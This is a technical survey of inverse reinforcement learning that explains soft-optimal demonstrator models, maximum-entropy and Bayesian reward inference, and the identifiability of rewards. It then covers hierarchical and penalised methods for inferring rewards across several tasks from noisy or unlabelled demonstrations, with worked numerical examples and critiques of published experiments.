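# Inverse reinforcement learning from multiple tasks and from noisy or unlabelled demonstrations

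## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the two main reasons for inferring a reward from behaviour. A machine might learn a skill from someone who has it, without anybody specifying the goal by hand. Or the reward may be of interest in itself, as when a biologist wants to know what an animal is pursuing. For teaching a skill, a reward is more useful than a copy of the actions when the surroundings change, because it still specifies which outcomes are good and an algorithm can work out new actions from it.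 In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. The model improved global route quality by 16–24%.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a set of demonstrations. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by one agent. The demonstrator is that agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, whether or not it acted well.

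### The Markov decision process

A migrating bird can fly on, which brings it closer to its destination but burns energy, or stop to feed, which refills its reserves but takes time. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) uses this choice to introduce the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions whose effects carry forward in time. It consists of states s, actions a, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states, actions and probabilities make up the environment, and an environment with one reward function is a task.

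A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected return is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s.

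The occupancy measure d(s,a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of d(s,a)r(s,a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward, which is why many methods try to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure or a summary of it.

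Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations in a known environment. The criterion for the best explanation depends on how the demonstrator is assumed to choose actions given a reward.

### The soft Bellman equations

If a model assumes that the demonstrator always takes the action with the highest Q-value, it gives any mistake a probability of zero. A reward can then explain demonstrations that contain a mistake only if it makes the mistaken action as good as the best one. The all-zero reward always does this, because it makes every action equally good. People often make mistakes, so a usable model has to give every action a nonzero probability.

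The usual way is to suppose that the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)

instead of the reward alone. The second term is a bonus for unpredictability (its average over actions is λ times the entropy of the action choice), and the number λ is the temperature. The best policy for this combined objective satisfies three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

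V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over actions a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The first is the ordinary Bellman equation, which sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The second replaces the usual maximum of Q over actions with a smooth approximation, hence the name "soft". The third gives the soft-optimal policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value. To solve the equations, one starts from any guess for V and applies the first two repeatedly. The solution is unique when γ is below 1.

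If two actions have Q-values 2 and 0, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time at λ = 1, 55% of the time at λ = 10, and almost always at λ = 0.1.

Economists developed this model independently and call it dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the agent always picks the best option, given small shocks to each option's appeal that it sees but the researcher does not. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices look random from outside and follow exactly the equations above, as Rawat and Rust show. The same λ can therefore represent a taste for variety, error, or the researcher's ignorance, and the researcher cannot tell which from choice data of this kind.

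With the policy in hand, the probability of a whole demonstration is a product:

P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Only the π(aₜ|sₜ) factors in the probability of a demonstration depend on the reward. Taking the logarithm turns the other factors into an additive constant, so fitting a reward means choosing one that makes Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) large.

### Maximum-entropy inference

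Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). For a stretch of road the features φ might be miles of motorway and the number of left turns, and θ holds the unknown weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the fitting rule in full, and the core of it is short. Set λ = 1. Each recorded action contributes log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ). Give this term the weight γᵗ and replace Q by its definition:

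γᵗ [θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Here the state that actually came next stands in for the average over possible next states. That is exact in a deterministic environment and a fair approximation with many demonstrations. Now add up the terms over the demonstration. Each V cancels against its neighbour until only the first remains (the last is zero, because nothing follows the end of the episode):

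Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) − V(s₀)

The derivative of the first part with respect to θ is the discounted feature count of the demonstration. For the second part, the derivative of V at a state is the average of the derivative of Q over actions, weighted by the policy. Unrolling that to the end of the episode gives the feature count that the soft-optimal policy would collect on average. So

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

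If the demonstrators drove more motorway miles than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It solves the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, computes the expected feature counts, moves θ a small step along the difference between the demonstrators' counts and the expected ones, and repeats until they match. If the true reward is linear in these features, the fitted policy earns the same return as the demonstrators under the true weights, even if the fitted weights are wrong.

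The name "maximum entropy" comes from a second way to derive the same rule. Many policies reproduce the observed feature counts. The derivation selects the most random of them, which adds no preference beyond what the counts require, and the weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraint. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the idea for whole paths. In a deterministic environment, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In an environment with chance, the same formula treats good luck as something the agent could choose, so the model gives too much probability to risky actions. The later "causal" version, which Gleave and Toyer derive, counts only the randomness in the actions.

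Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units logged over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for a rival model that applied a softmax to ordinary Q-values at each junction and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Those margins are modest, but the two models differed much more in the probability they gave the real route. The average log probability of a withheld route was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the rival, so the maximum-entropy model typically gave the real route almost three times the probability.

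### Bayesian inference

Maximum-entropy fitting returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) × P(demonstrations | r)

The first factor is the prior, what one believes about rewards before seeing any behaviour. The second is the likelihood, in which each action has probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where β = 1/λ expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill.

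For example, an agent chooses between left and right ten times and goes left eight times. One candidate reward implies an 80% chance of going left each time, and another implies a 50% chance. The observed choices are 6.9 times as probable under the first reward as under the second. If the two rewards were equally probable before the choices were observed, the first now has a probability of 0.87.

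The prior expresses outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian or Gaussian prior when most states probably carry negligible reward, and a Beta prior when a few goal states carry a lot and the rest little. They also prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward under the posterior, because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward. In practice one cannot compute that average exactly, so their algorithm estimates it by taking a random walk through the space of rewards, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability, and averaging the rewards it visits. On random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, this came closer to the true reward than the earlier method of Ng and Russell, though in 2022 Gleave and Toyer still described Bayesian methods as hard to scale beyond small problems.

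The likelihood has a drawback: it uses the Q-values of a perfect maximiser (hard Q-values) instead of soft ones, so the modelled agent may make a mistake now but plans as if it will never make another. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the effect with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. With hard Q-values, the agent is equally likely to take either branch at the first junction, so the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Soft Q-values include both routes beyond the shared stretch, so each of the three routes gets a probability of one third.

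### What one demonstrator in one environment leaves open

Return to the agent that picks the left of two options 80% of the time, and suppose the record is so long that the 80% is beyond doubt. Dividing one soft-optimal probability by the other gives

0.8 / 0.2 = exp((Q(left) − Q(right))/λ)

so (value gap)/λ = ln 4, about 1.39. The data contain nothing else. A gap of 1.39 at temperature 1 fits perfectly, and so does a gap of 13.9 at temperature 10: a strong preference pursued sloppily looks just like a weak one pursued with care. In general, multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The level is free as well. Values of 1.39 and 0 fit no better than 101.39 and 100.

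When decisions follow one another there is a further freedom, and it does more damage. Take any function h of the state and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

The agent now receives a payment on arriving in a state and hands it back on leaving. Substituting into the soft Bellman equations shows that every Q(s,a) falls by h(s), the same amount for all actions in that state. Differences between actions stay put, and so does the policy. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that, at a known temperature, it is the whole of the ambiguity. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v one cares to write down, exactly one reward produces that policy with v as its value function:

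r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 entries. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves the reward with 10 degrees of freedom, one per state.

Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which fits any soft-optimal behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. Suppose the agent goes left because there is food at the end of the left passage. The reward λ log π instead values the left turn itself. As long as the food stays where it is, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour. If the food moves to the right passage, an agent with the true reward goes right 80% of the time, while one with the reward λ log π keeps going left. (Shaping would still be harmless if its terms were recalculated for the new layout,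 but here they were calculated for the old one and fixed in r(s,a).) A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the reward will predict behaviour in another, and such prediction was the main reason to infer a reward rather than copy the actions. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine that reward up to a constant.

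Failing that, researchers use a convention to choose one of the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Zhu and colleagues require the rewards in each state to average zero across actions, which removes shaping, and fix the size of the reward at one, which removes joint scaling. For the left-or-right agent, with both options weighted equally, this convention gives rewards of +1 and −1 and a temperature of 1.44. Economists more often assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state, for instance that leaving a market pays nothing. Neither convention comes from the data, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions even when the fit is perfect.

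### Several tasks, imperfect behaviour, missing labels

All of this assumes a single demonstrator who pursues one goal with a steady, fairly low level of randomness. These assumptions seldom hold for collections of real demonstrations.

Demonstrations may cover several tasks. The taxi data are a mild case, since every trip had its own destination, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the same road preferences applied to all of them. More generally, the tasks have different rewards that share structure, and the question is how much demonstrations of one task help in inferring the reward for another.

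The behaviour may also be poor. A constant temperature accounts for random mistakes that become rarer the more reward they lose, but not for a novice who reliably makes the same mistake, or for a group in which some demonstrators are much more careful than others and each would need their own temperature.

Demonstrations may also lack labels saying which goal they served, who produced them, or whether they were any good. The harm is most obvious when the goal label is missing. Suppose a hall has three exits at positions −1, 0 and +1. One visitor wants the left exit and another wants the right one, and each receives a reward of minus the squared distance between the exit taken and the exit wanted. At temperature 1, the first visitor leaves by the left exit 72% of the time, the middle 27% and the right 1%. The second visitor's percentages are reversed. Now suppose we pool the records without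 names and fit a single reward of the same form, −(x − c)², where c is the exit the supposed single visitor wants. Matching the average position, which is 0, gives c = 0. The fitted reward therefore peaks at the middle exit, which neither visitor wanted. It predicts that people leave that way 58% of the time, and a policy that maximises it always takes that exit.

A more flexible reward, with a free number for each exit, would avoid the false peak and reproduce the pooled shares of 37%, 27% and 37%. It would still misdescribe both visitors, because it would represent them as one visitor with no preference between left and right. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Michini and How, describes a related computational problem. Fitting one reward to all the data requires a search through very complicated rewards, while sorting the data into groups first allows simple rewards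 to be used.

### How to tell whether the answer is right

The raw distance between the inferred reward and the true one is a misleading test of accuracy. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy, so a large distance can be harmless, while two rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behaviour. The distance is meaningful only after both rewards have been centred and scaled in the same way. Where there are several groups, the inferred groups must also be matched to the true ones, because their numbering is arbitrary.

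Another test is to train a policy on the inferred reward and score it under the true one. The shortfall from the best possible return is called the suboptimality gap. In the hall, always leaving by the middle exit has a gap of 1 for each visitor. This measure does not register harmless differences in the reward, but in the training environment it does not register harmful ones either. For example, the empty reward λ log π would pass the test there but fail once the food was moved. Like reward distance, the suboptimality gap requires knowing the true reward, so both are used mainly in simulations.

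With real people or animals, the usual substitute is held-out likelihood, the average log probability that the fitted model gives to demonstrations not used to fit it. In the hall, the single compromise reward scores −1.29 per choice, which is worse than the −1.10 from guessing all three exits with equal probability. The two true rewards, each applied to the right visitor, score −0.64. Held-out likelihood can be used to detect a bad model of behaviour, but it cannot be used to distinguish between rewards that imply the same policy.

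The adjusted Rand index is the standard score for methods that sort demonstrations into groups. It measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of demonstrations belongs together, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, even if the groups are labelled differently, and random ones score about 0. The correction matters in small samples. Suppose six demonstrations form two true groups of three, and a method puts one demonstration in the wrong group. The two groupings still agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, but the adjusted index is only 0.32.

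## A shared Bayesian prior over the rewards of several tasks

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each task its own reward but assumes that all the rewards come from one distribution, which it infers along with them. If each task is a visitor and the visitors want different exits, a single reward fitted to all the visitors would not describe any of them. Fitting a separate reward to each would ignore what they have in common, which is a problem when each has left only a short record.

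Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, worked this idea out for tasks that share an environment and differ in their rewards. The tasks can be different jobs that one agent carries out, or the same job as done by people with different preferences. The mathematics is the same in both cases:

φ ~ η

(r_m, π_m) ~ φ, for each task m = 1, …, M

d_m ~ π_m

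The sign "~" means "is a random draw from". The researcher chooses the hyperprior η, a distribution over priors. A prior φ drawn from η describes which rewards and policies are common in this population of tasks. Each task m has a reward r_m and a policy π_m drawn from φ, and following π_m produces the demonstration d_m. The researcher sees only the demonstrations and infers the rewards and φ from them.

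In this model the researcher knows which task each demonstration belongs to. Arora and Doshi use "multi-task" for a harder problem, in which the demonstrations arrive mixed together and the method must also infer which reward produced each one.

### Why data on one task inform the others

Suppose a researcher uses short records of four drivers' trips to estimate how long a delay each driver would accept to avoid a toll, and gets 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 minutes, or a variance of 4. The four estimates have a variance of 6.7 around their mean of 5. Noise accounts for 4 of that, leaving 2.7 for real differences between the drivers.

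Since 2.7/6.7 is 0.4, the best guess for each driver keeps 40% of the distance from the mean. The estimates become 3.8, 4.6, 5.4 and 6.2 minutes. If the mean and the spread are right, the typical error falls from 2 minutes to about 1.3. A driver with ten times as many trips would have a noise variance of only 0.4 and would keep 87% of the distance, so an estimate of 8 would move only to 7.6. For a new driver with no record, the best guess is 5.

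The shared prior makes an unusual driver with a short record look more ordinary than he or she is. Four drivers are also too few to pin down the spread, so treating 2.7 as a known number, a shortcut called empirical Bayes, is risky. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead average over all the priors φ that remain plausible given the demonstrations. Perception researchers pool data in the same way when each subject supplies only tens to hundreds of trials, as in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*.

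Pooling helps only as far as the assumed shape of the prior fits the population. In the hall with three exits, a bell-shaped prior would learn a mean at the middle exit and a wide spread. The wide spread is harmless to the two visitors, whose own records would dominate. But the best guess for a third visitor would be the middle exit, which neither of the others wanted. (A Dirichlet process, which sorts demonstrations into groups, can represent two separate peaks.)

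More tasks in the same environment also do not resolve the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping imply the same policy there, so only the prior can favour one over another.

### The reward-policy model

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf propose two versions of φ. One, the reward-policy model, starts from the reward, as most Bayesian methods do. It requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one across the states. Fixing the total removes the ambiguity between the scale of the reward and the temperature.

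The prior over such budgets is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per state. A state's average share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum makes the tasks more similar. With three states and parameters 8, 1 and 1, the first state gets 80% of the reward on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 28 points, because most tasks put nearly all the reward on a single state. Inferring the parameters therefore shows both which states tend to be rewarding and how well one task's rewards predict another's.

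With a Dirichlet distribution, however, the model cannot learn that demonstrators who value one state also tend to value another, because a larger share for one state always implies smaller expected shares for the others.

Each demonstrator also has an inverse temperature β_m, drawn from a Gamma distribution, a two-parameter distribution over positive numbers. The hyperprior generates those two parameters as well, so demonstrations from careful agents raise the expected β_m of the others. Given r_m and β_m, the policy is the softmax that Ramachandran and Amir used, with probabilities proportional to exp(β_m Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the hard Q-value.

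The simplest way to compute the posterior is to guess many times and weight the guesses. The Monte Carlo algorithm repeats these steps for k = 1, …, K:

1. Draw the Dirichlet and Gamma parameters from the hyperprior.
2. For each task m, draw a reward and an inverse temperature from those distributions.
3. Solve the task for Q* and compute the softmax policy.
4. Compute p_m, the probability that this policy gives to the actions recorded in demonstration d_m.

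It then gives draw k the weight

q(k) = Π p_m(k) / Σ Π p_m(j)

where the products run over the tasks and the sum runs over all K draws j. The estimated reward for task m is the average of its K sampled rewards under these weights. Transfer between tasks happens here. A draw whose shared parameters suit most of the tasks tends to get a larger weight, and that weight applies to all of its rewards.

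The same product makes the algorithm impractical when there are many tasks. Suppose that a random reward fits a given demonstration well one time in ten. With one task, about 1,000 of 10,000 draws are good. With four tasks, a draw has to fit all four demonstrations well, and only about one in 10,000 does. With 20 tasks, the chance is 10⁻²⁰. Almost all the weight then goes to the draw that fits least badly, so the "average" reward for every task is a single random guess. Longer demonstrations have a similar effect, because each p_m is a product over actions.

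Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note that the weighting step makes it hard to obtain guarantees for a finite number of draws, and they offer a Metropolis–Hastings sampler as an alternative. Such a sampler keeps a current guess, proposes a replacement, and accepts or rejects it based on their relative probabilities. If it changes one task's reward at a time, each step needs a good draw for only that task. The sampler still has to solve a planning problem for each new reward, as does the Monte Carlo algorithm, which solves 200,000 of them for 10,000 draws and 20 tasks.

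### The policy-optimality model

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the softmax assumption "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their policy-optimality model replaces it with a prior over how far the demonstrator's policy is from optimal. The model first infers the demonstrator's policy without using reward, then infers which rewards would make that policy nearly optimal.

Karlsson's master's thesis, *Learning to Play Games from Multiple Imperfect Teachers* (2014), which Dimitrakakis examined, implements the first stage by counting the demonstrator's actions in each state. Each state has a Dirichlet prior over actions, and every recorded action adds one to the matching parameter. A policy sampled from the posterior imitates the demonstrator in states with plenty of data and acts almost at random elsewhere.

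For the second stage, take a finite list of candidate rewards. The loss of policy π under candidate r is the largest shortfall from the optimal value at any state:

ℓ(π, r) = max over s of [V*(s) − V^π(s)]

The policy is ε-optimal for r if this loss is below ε. For a given ε, the model uses a uniform distribution over the candidate rewards for which the policy is ε-optimal, or weights them in proportion to prior weights if the researcher has any. Because ε is unknown, the model averages over it with a prior such as the exponential distribution, under which P(ε > x) = exp(−cx). Other methods use ε as a hard limit on the demonstrator's error.

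Karlsson used c = 10. Suppose a sampled policy has a loss of 0 under candidate A, 0.1 under B and 0.5 under C. With probability 0.632, ε is below 0.1, and only A qualifies. With probability 0.361, it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and A and B share the belief equally. With the remaining probability, 0.007, all three share it equally. The total belief is 0.81 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.002 for C. Repeating this for K sampled policies and averaging gives the posterior over the candidates. Since belief changes only when ε crosses one of the losses, the integral over ε reduces to a finite sum.

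In the policy-optimality model, a flat reward, meaning one that is equal in every state, always gives zero loss, so no other candidate can be more probable when the prior weights are even. The softmax model avoids this problem because it predicts random actions under a flat reward, so purposeful behaviour makes that reward much less probable. The policy-optimality model has to rely on the choice of candidates to keep flat and nearly flat rewards from affecting the result.

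For several tasks, the Monte Carlo algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw N candidate rewards.
2. For k = 1, …, K, draw a prior over policies and a prior over the candidates from the hyperprior.
3. In each of those rounds, draw one policy for every task m from the posterior given d_m.
4. For each task, compute the losses of its K policies under the N candidates and spread the belief as above.

The algorithm has no weights to multiply, so adding tasks does not make the estimate collapse. But it also loses most of the benefit of the hierarchy, because it never reweights the shared priors by how well they explain the demonstrations, and the posterior for task m depends only on that task's demonstrations, d_m.

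### What the error bound covers

For the policy-optimality model, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf bound the error that comes from using K samples instead of the exact posterior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function is at most

(2 + ½√ln K) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With K = 10,000 samples and γ = 0.95, this is about 0.70, where values range up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20. With 100 samples it is 6.1, nearly a third of the range, and with a million it is 0.08.

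The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded samples is likely to stray from its expectation. The error is small with probability 1 − δ and otherwise might be as large as the whole range. Setting δ = 2/√K and adding the contributions of these two cases gives the formula. The argument bounds the error at one state at a time, but the theorem is about the error at the worst state. Covering all the states of a 20-state environment at once would raise 0.70 to about 0.79, so this slip matters little in small problems.

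The theorem holds only for a finite set of candidate rewards. Extending it to a continuous range would require a fine grid of candidates and an assumption that similar rewards have similar values, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do not pursue this. The theorem also concerns only the distance between the sampled answer and the exact posterior. If the true reward is missing from the set, or the demonstrations are too short to reveal it, more samples will not help.

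### Experiments on chains and random environments

The most important baseline is the same pair's single-reward sampler, from *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011). It uses Metropolis–Hastings to infer one reward and one inverse temperature, with a uniform prior on each state's reward. In tests on random environments and mazes, its policies outperformed the demonstrators under the demonstrators' own rewards, even when the demonstrators were nearly optimal. A softmax demonstrator errs at random, and the sampler attributes these errors to temperature, so the learned policy doesn't reproduce them. The paper also proposed, among other extensions, a hyperprior for populations of agents.

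The multitask experiments began with the chain task, a row of states with a small reward at the start and a large one at the end. In a version with random rewards, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf spread 10 demonstrations over 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks and compared the reward-policy model with an imitator, which copies the observed actions. The model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. Pooling should produce this result, but the result is weak evidence that pooling helped. With ten tasks there is only one demonstration for each, and an imitator does badly on so little data. A Bayesian method that treated every task separately might have shown the same growing advantage.

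On a single five-state chain, longer demonstrations favoured the policy-optimality model, which consistently outperformed the imitator. The reward-policy model with plain Monte Carlo converged slowly, as expected, since its weights concentrate with more data.

The main test used random environments with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration of each. The demonstrators followed softmax policies with inverse temperatures between 2 and 8. The measure was the suboptimality gap summed over all states and averaged over 100 runs. The baselines were the single-reward sampler, Ng and Russell's linear programme, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and MWAL, a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire that guards against the worst possible reward. The single-reward sampler again beat the demonstrators, and the reward-policy model with Metropolis–Hastings did clearly better still. As the number of tasks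 grew, the multitask model improved while the single-reward sampler slowly got worse, because it assumed that all the demonstrations shared one reward.

The experiment shows that letting the rewards differ works better than forcing them to be equal. It does not show how much of the improvement is due to the shared prior, since no baseline fitted each task separately with the same sampler. The conditions were also ideal, because the task rewards came from Dirichlet distributions with Gamma-distributed parameters and the demonstrators were softmax agents, as the model assumes. Only the reward-policy model showed gains from multiple tasks, because the policy-optimality model was tested on one task at a time.

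The experiments leave other questions open. They use small environments with known transition probabilities, where planning takes a fraction of a second, so the number of planning problems hardly matters. Each state has its own reward, so what the model learns about one set of states does not carry over to a different layout. None of the demonstrations came from humans or animals, although behavioural experiments were one of the intended uses.

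### Attempts at larger problems

Karlsson tried to apply the policy-optimality model to board games. The thesis describes states by features, estimates values from sample games by least squares, and computes losses only over states that appear in the demonstrations. In a random environment with 20 states and five demonstrators who shared a reward, raising the number of candidate rewards from 20 to 60 lowered the loss, but raising it to 120 did not lower the loss further. Adding demonstrations soon stopped helping, because the result could be no better than the best candidate reward.

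Karlsson then gave each demonstrator a different reward by adding random noise to a common one. The average of the five inferred rewards produced a policy that did better under the common reward than any demonstrator's own policy. In noughts and crosses, with 13 features and three artificial players who each ignored some of them, the averaged reward also did better than the three separately inferred ones. Averaging was bound to help somewhat in these experiments, because the demonstrators' errors were independent by design or fell on different features. Karlsson found the method slow, because it has to evaluate every pair of policy and reward. Karlsson also found it sensitive to its settings, and choosing them requires knowing the rough size of the values in advance.

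In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) put a hyperprior on the reward prior and another prior on the inverse temperature, then used gradients instead of sampling to find the single most probable reward. Their hierarchy has a different purpose, to make the result for one reward less dependent on a badly chosen prior.

They also question the use of average rewards, which the reward-policy model outputs for each task. In their example, a five-state chain has rewards of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right, and the demonstrator moves right in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the best action in the first state under the posterior average reward is to go back to the start, while the most probable reward gives the correct policy. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the average reward gives the smallest expected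 loss. When data are limited, many rewards remain possible, and the policy that does best on average across them may differ from the demonstrator's.

In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) considered multitask methods built on Bayesian inference too computationally demanding for complex environments and used maximum-entropy fitting instead. Later work has removed much of this obstacle for a single reward. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to output a probability distribution over Q-values. Computing Q-values from a reward requires planning, but recovering a reward from Q-values takes one application of the Bellman equation, so the method does not have to solve the task repeatedly.

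On 100 random grids of 64 cells, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation. The method also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations. In Pong it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for a strong method without uncertainty estimates. But it takes the prior over rewards as given and infers one reward at a time. A multitask version would also have to learn the prior.

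Samplers for several rewards are still used on small problems. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a Dirichlet-process prior on a grid of 100 states with 20 demonstrations. Their sampler updates one demonstration's group or one group's reward at a time, which avoids multiplying weights across the whole data set and allows the work to run in parallel. Eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast. But the adjusted Rand index for the groups fell from 0.91 with two processors to 0.14 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen. The processors' copies of each reward drifted apart until the program no longer matched them to each other. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating the rewards in one place, which should fix this.

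In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from large numbers of tasks without such a prior. They arrange the demonstrators' action preferences in a table with one row per task and assume that every row is a weighted sum of k shared rows. Under a fixed convention for potential shaping, the reward depends almost linearly on those preferences, so the intensive computation is needed only for the k shared rows, however many tasks there are. A task can also lack data on some states if the tasks that have data on them are varied enough. With 128 tasks, the method ran up to 13 times as fast as fitting each task separately. Unlike the Bayesian models, it returns a single reward for each task instead of a distribution that shows how uncertain the reward is.

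## Shared reward components and meta-learning for new tasks

Often the earlier tasks are useful mainly for learning the reward of a new task that has only one or two demonstrations. Researchers have shared structure with the new task by penalising differences between rewards, by learning a good starting point for the fit, and by summarising each task in a hidden variable. In most of this work, each demonstration is labelled with its task.

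### Penalising differences between rewards

Gleave and Habryka give each task i its own weights θᵢ in a linear reward and assume that most tasks have weights near the average, θ̄. For each task they maximise

Σ log P(τ) − (κ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where the sum runs over the task's demonstrations τ and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Each reward therefore has a common part, θ̄, and a task part, θᵢ − θ̄, and only the task part incurs a penalty. The gradient is the usual difference between observed and expected feature counts, minus κ(θᵢ − θ̄). During fitting, the algorithm keeps resetting θ̄ to the mean of the current weights. The penalty acts like a bell-shaped prior around θ̄, as in a hierarchical Bayesian model, but the method returns a single reward for each task.

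For example, suppose a driver's reward has one weight θ, for taking the motorway instead of the back road, and the temperature is 1. On trips to work, the driver took the motorway 800 times out of 1,000, which gives θ₁ = ln 4, or 1.39. There are records of only two trips to the shops, both by motorway. Fitted alone, θ₂ grows without limit, because the likelihood keeps rising as the predicted probability of the motorway approaches 100%. With κ = 1, the fit stops where the pull of the two trips equals the pull of the penalty:

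2 × (1 − P(motorway)) = θ₂ − θ̄

The solution is θ₂ = 1.90, which gives the motorway a probability of 87%. The weight for trips to work hardly changes, because the data from 1,000 trips far outweigh the penalty.

Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. For agent A, silver was rewarding and gold was neutral. The reverse was true for agent B, and both were rewarding for a third agent. The algorithm was not told which material each cell contained, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell. It had 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and a few from the third. Two demonstrations of the new task were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run one was enough. Using only demonstrations of the new task, the best run needed at least 50, and with 100, several runs still produced policies with negative returns.

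The saving is large only if the other 2,000 demonstrations already exist. The conditions were also favourable, since the demonstrators were soft-optimal, as the method assumes, and the three rewards differed only for gold and silver.

A penalty on weights is less suitable when the reward is a neural network, because a small change in one parameter may alter the output greatly while a large change in another does almost nothing. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, had already penalised differences in the rewards themselves. They assume that a demonstrator has a baseline reward r_b, such as the effort of holding each posture, and changes it as little as possible for each task. They choose r_b and all the task rewards rᵢ together to minimise

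Σ [−log P(demonstrations of task i | rᵢ) + D(rᵢ, r_b)]

where the sum runs over tasks and D measures how much the two rewards differ across states.

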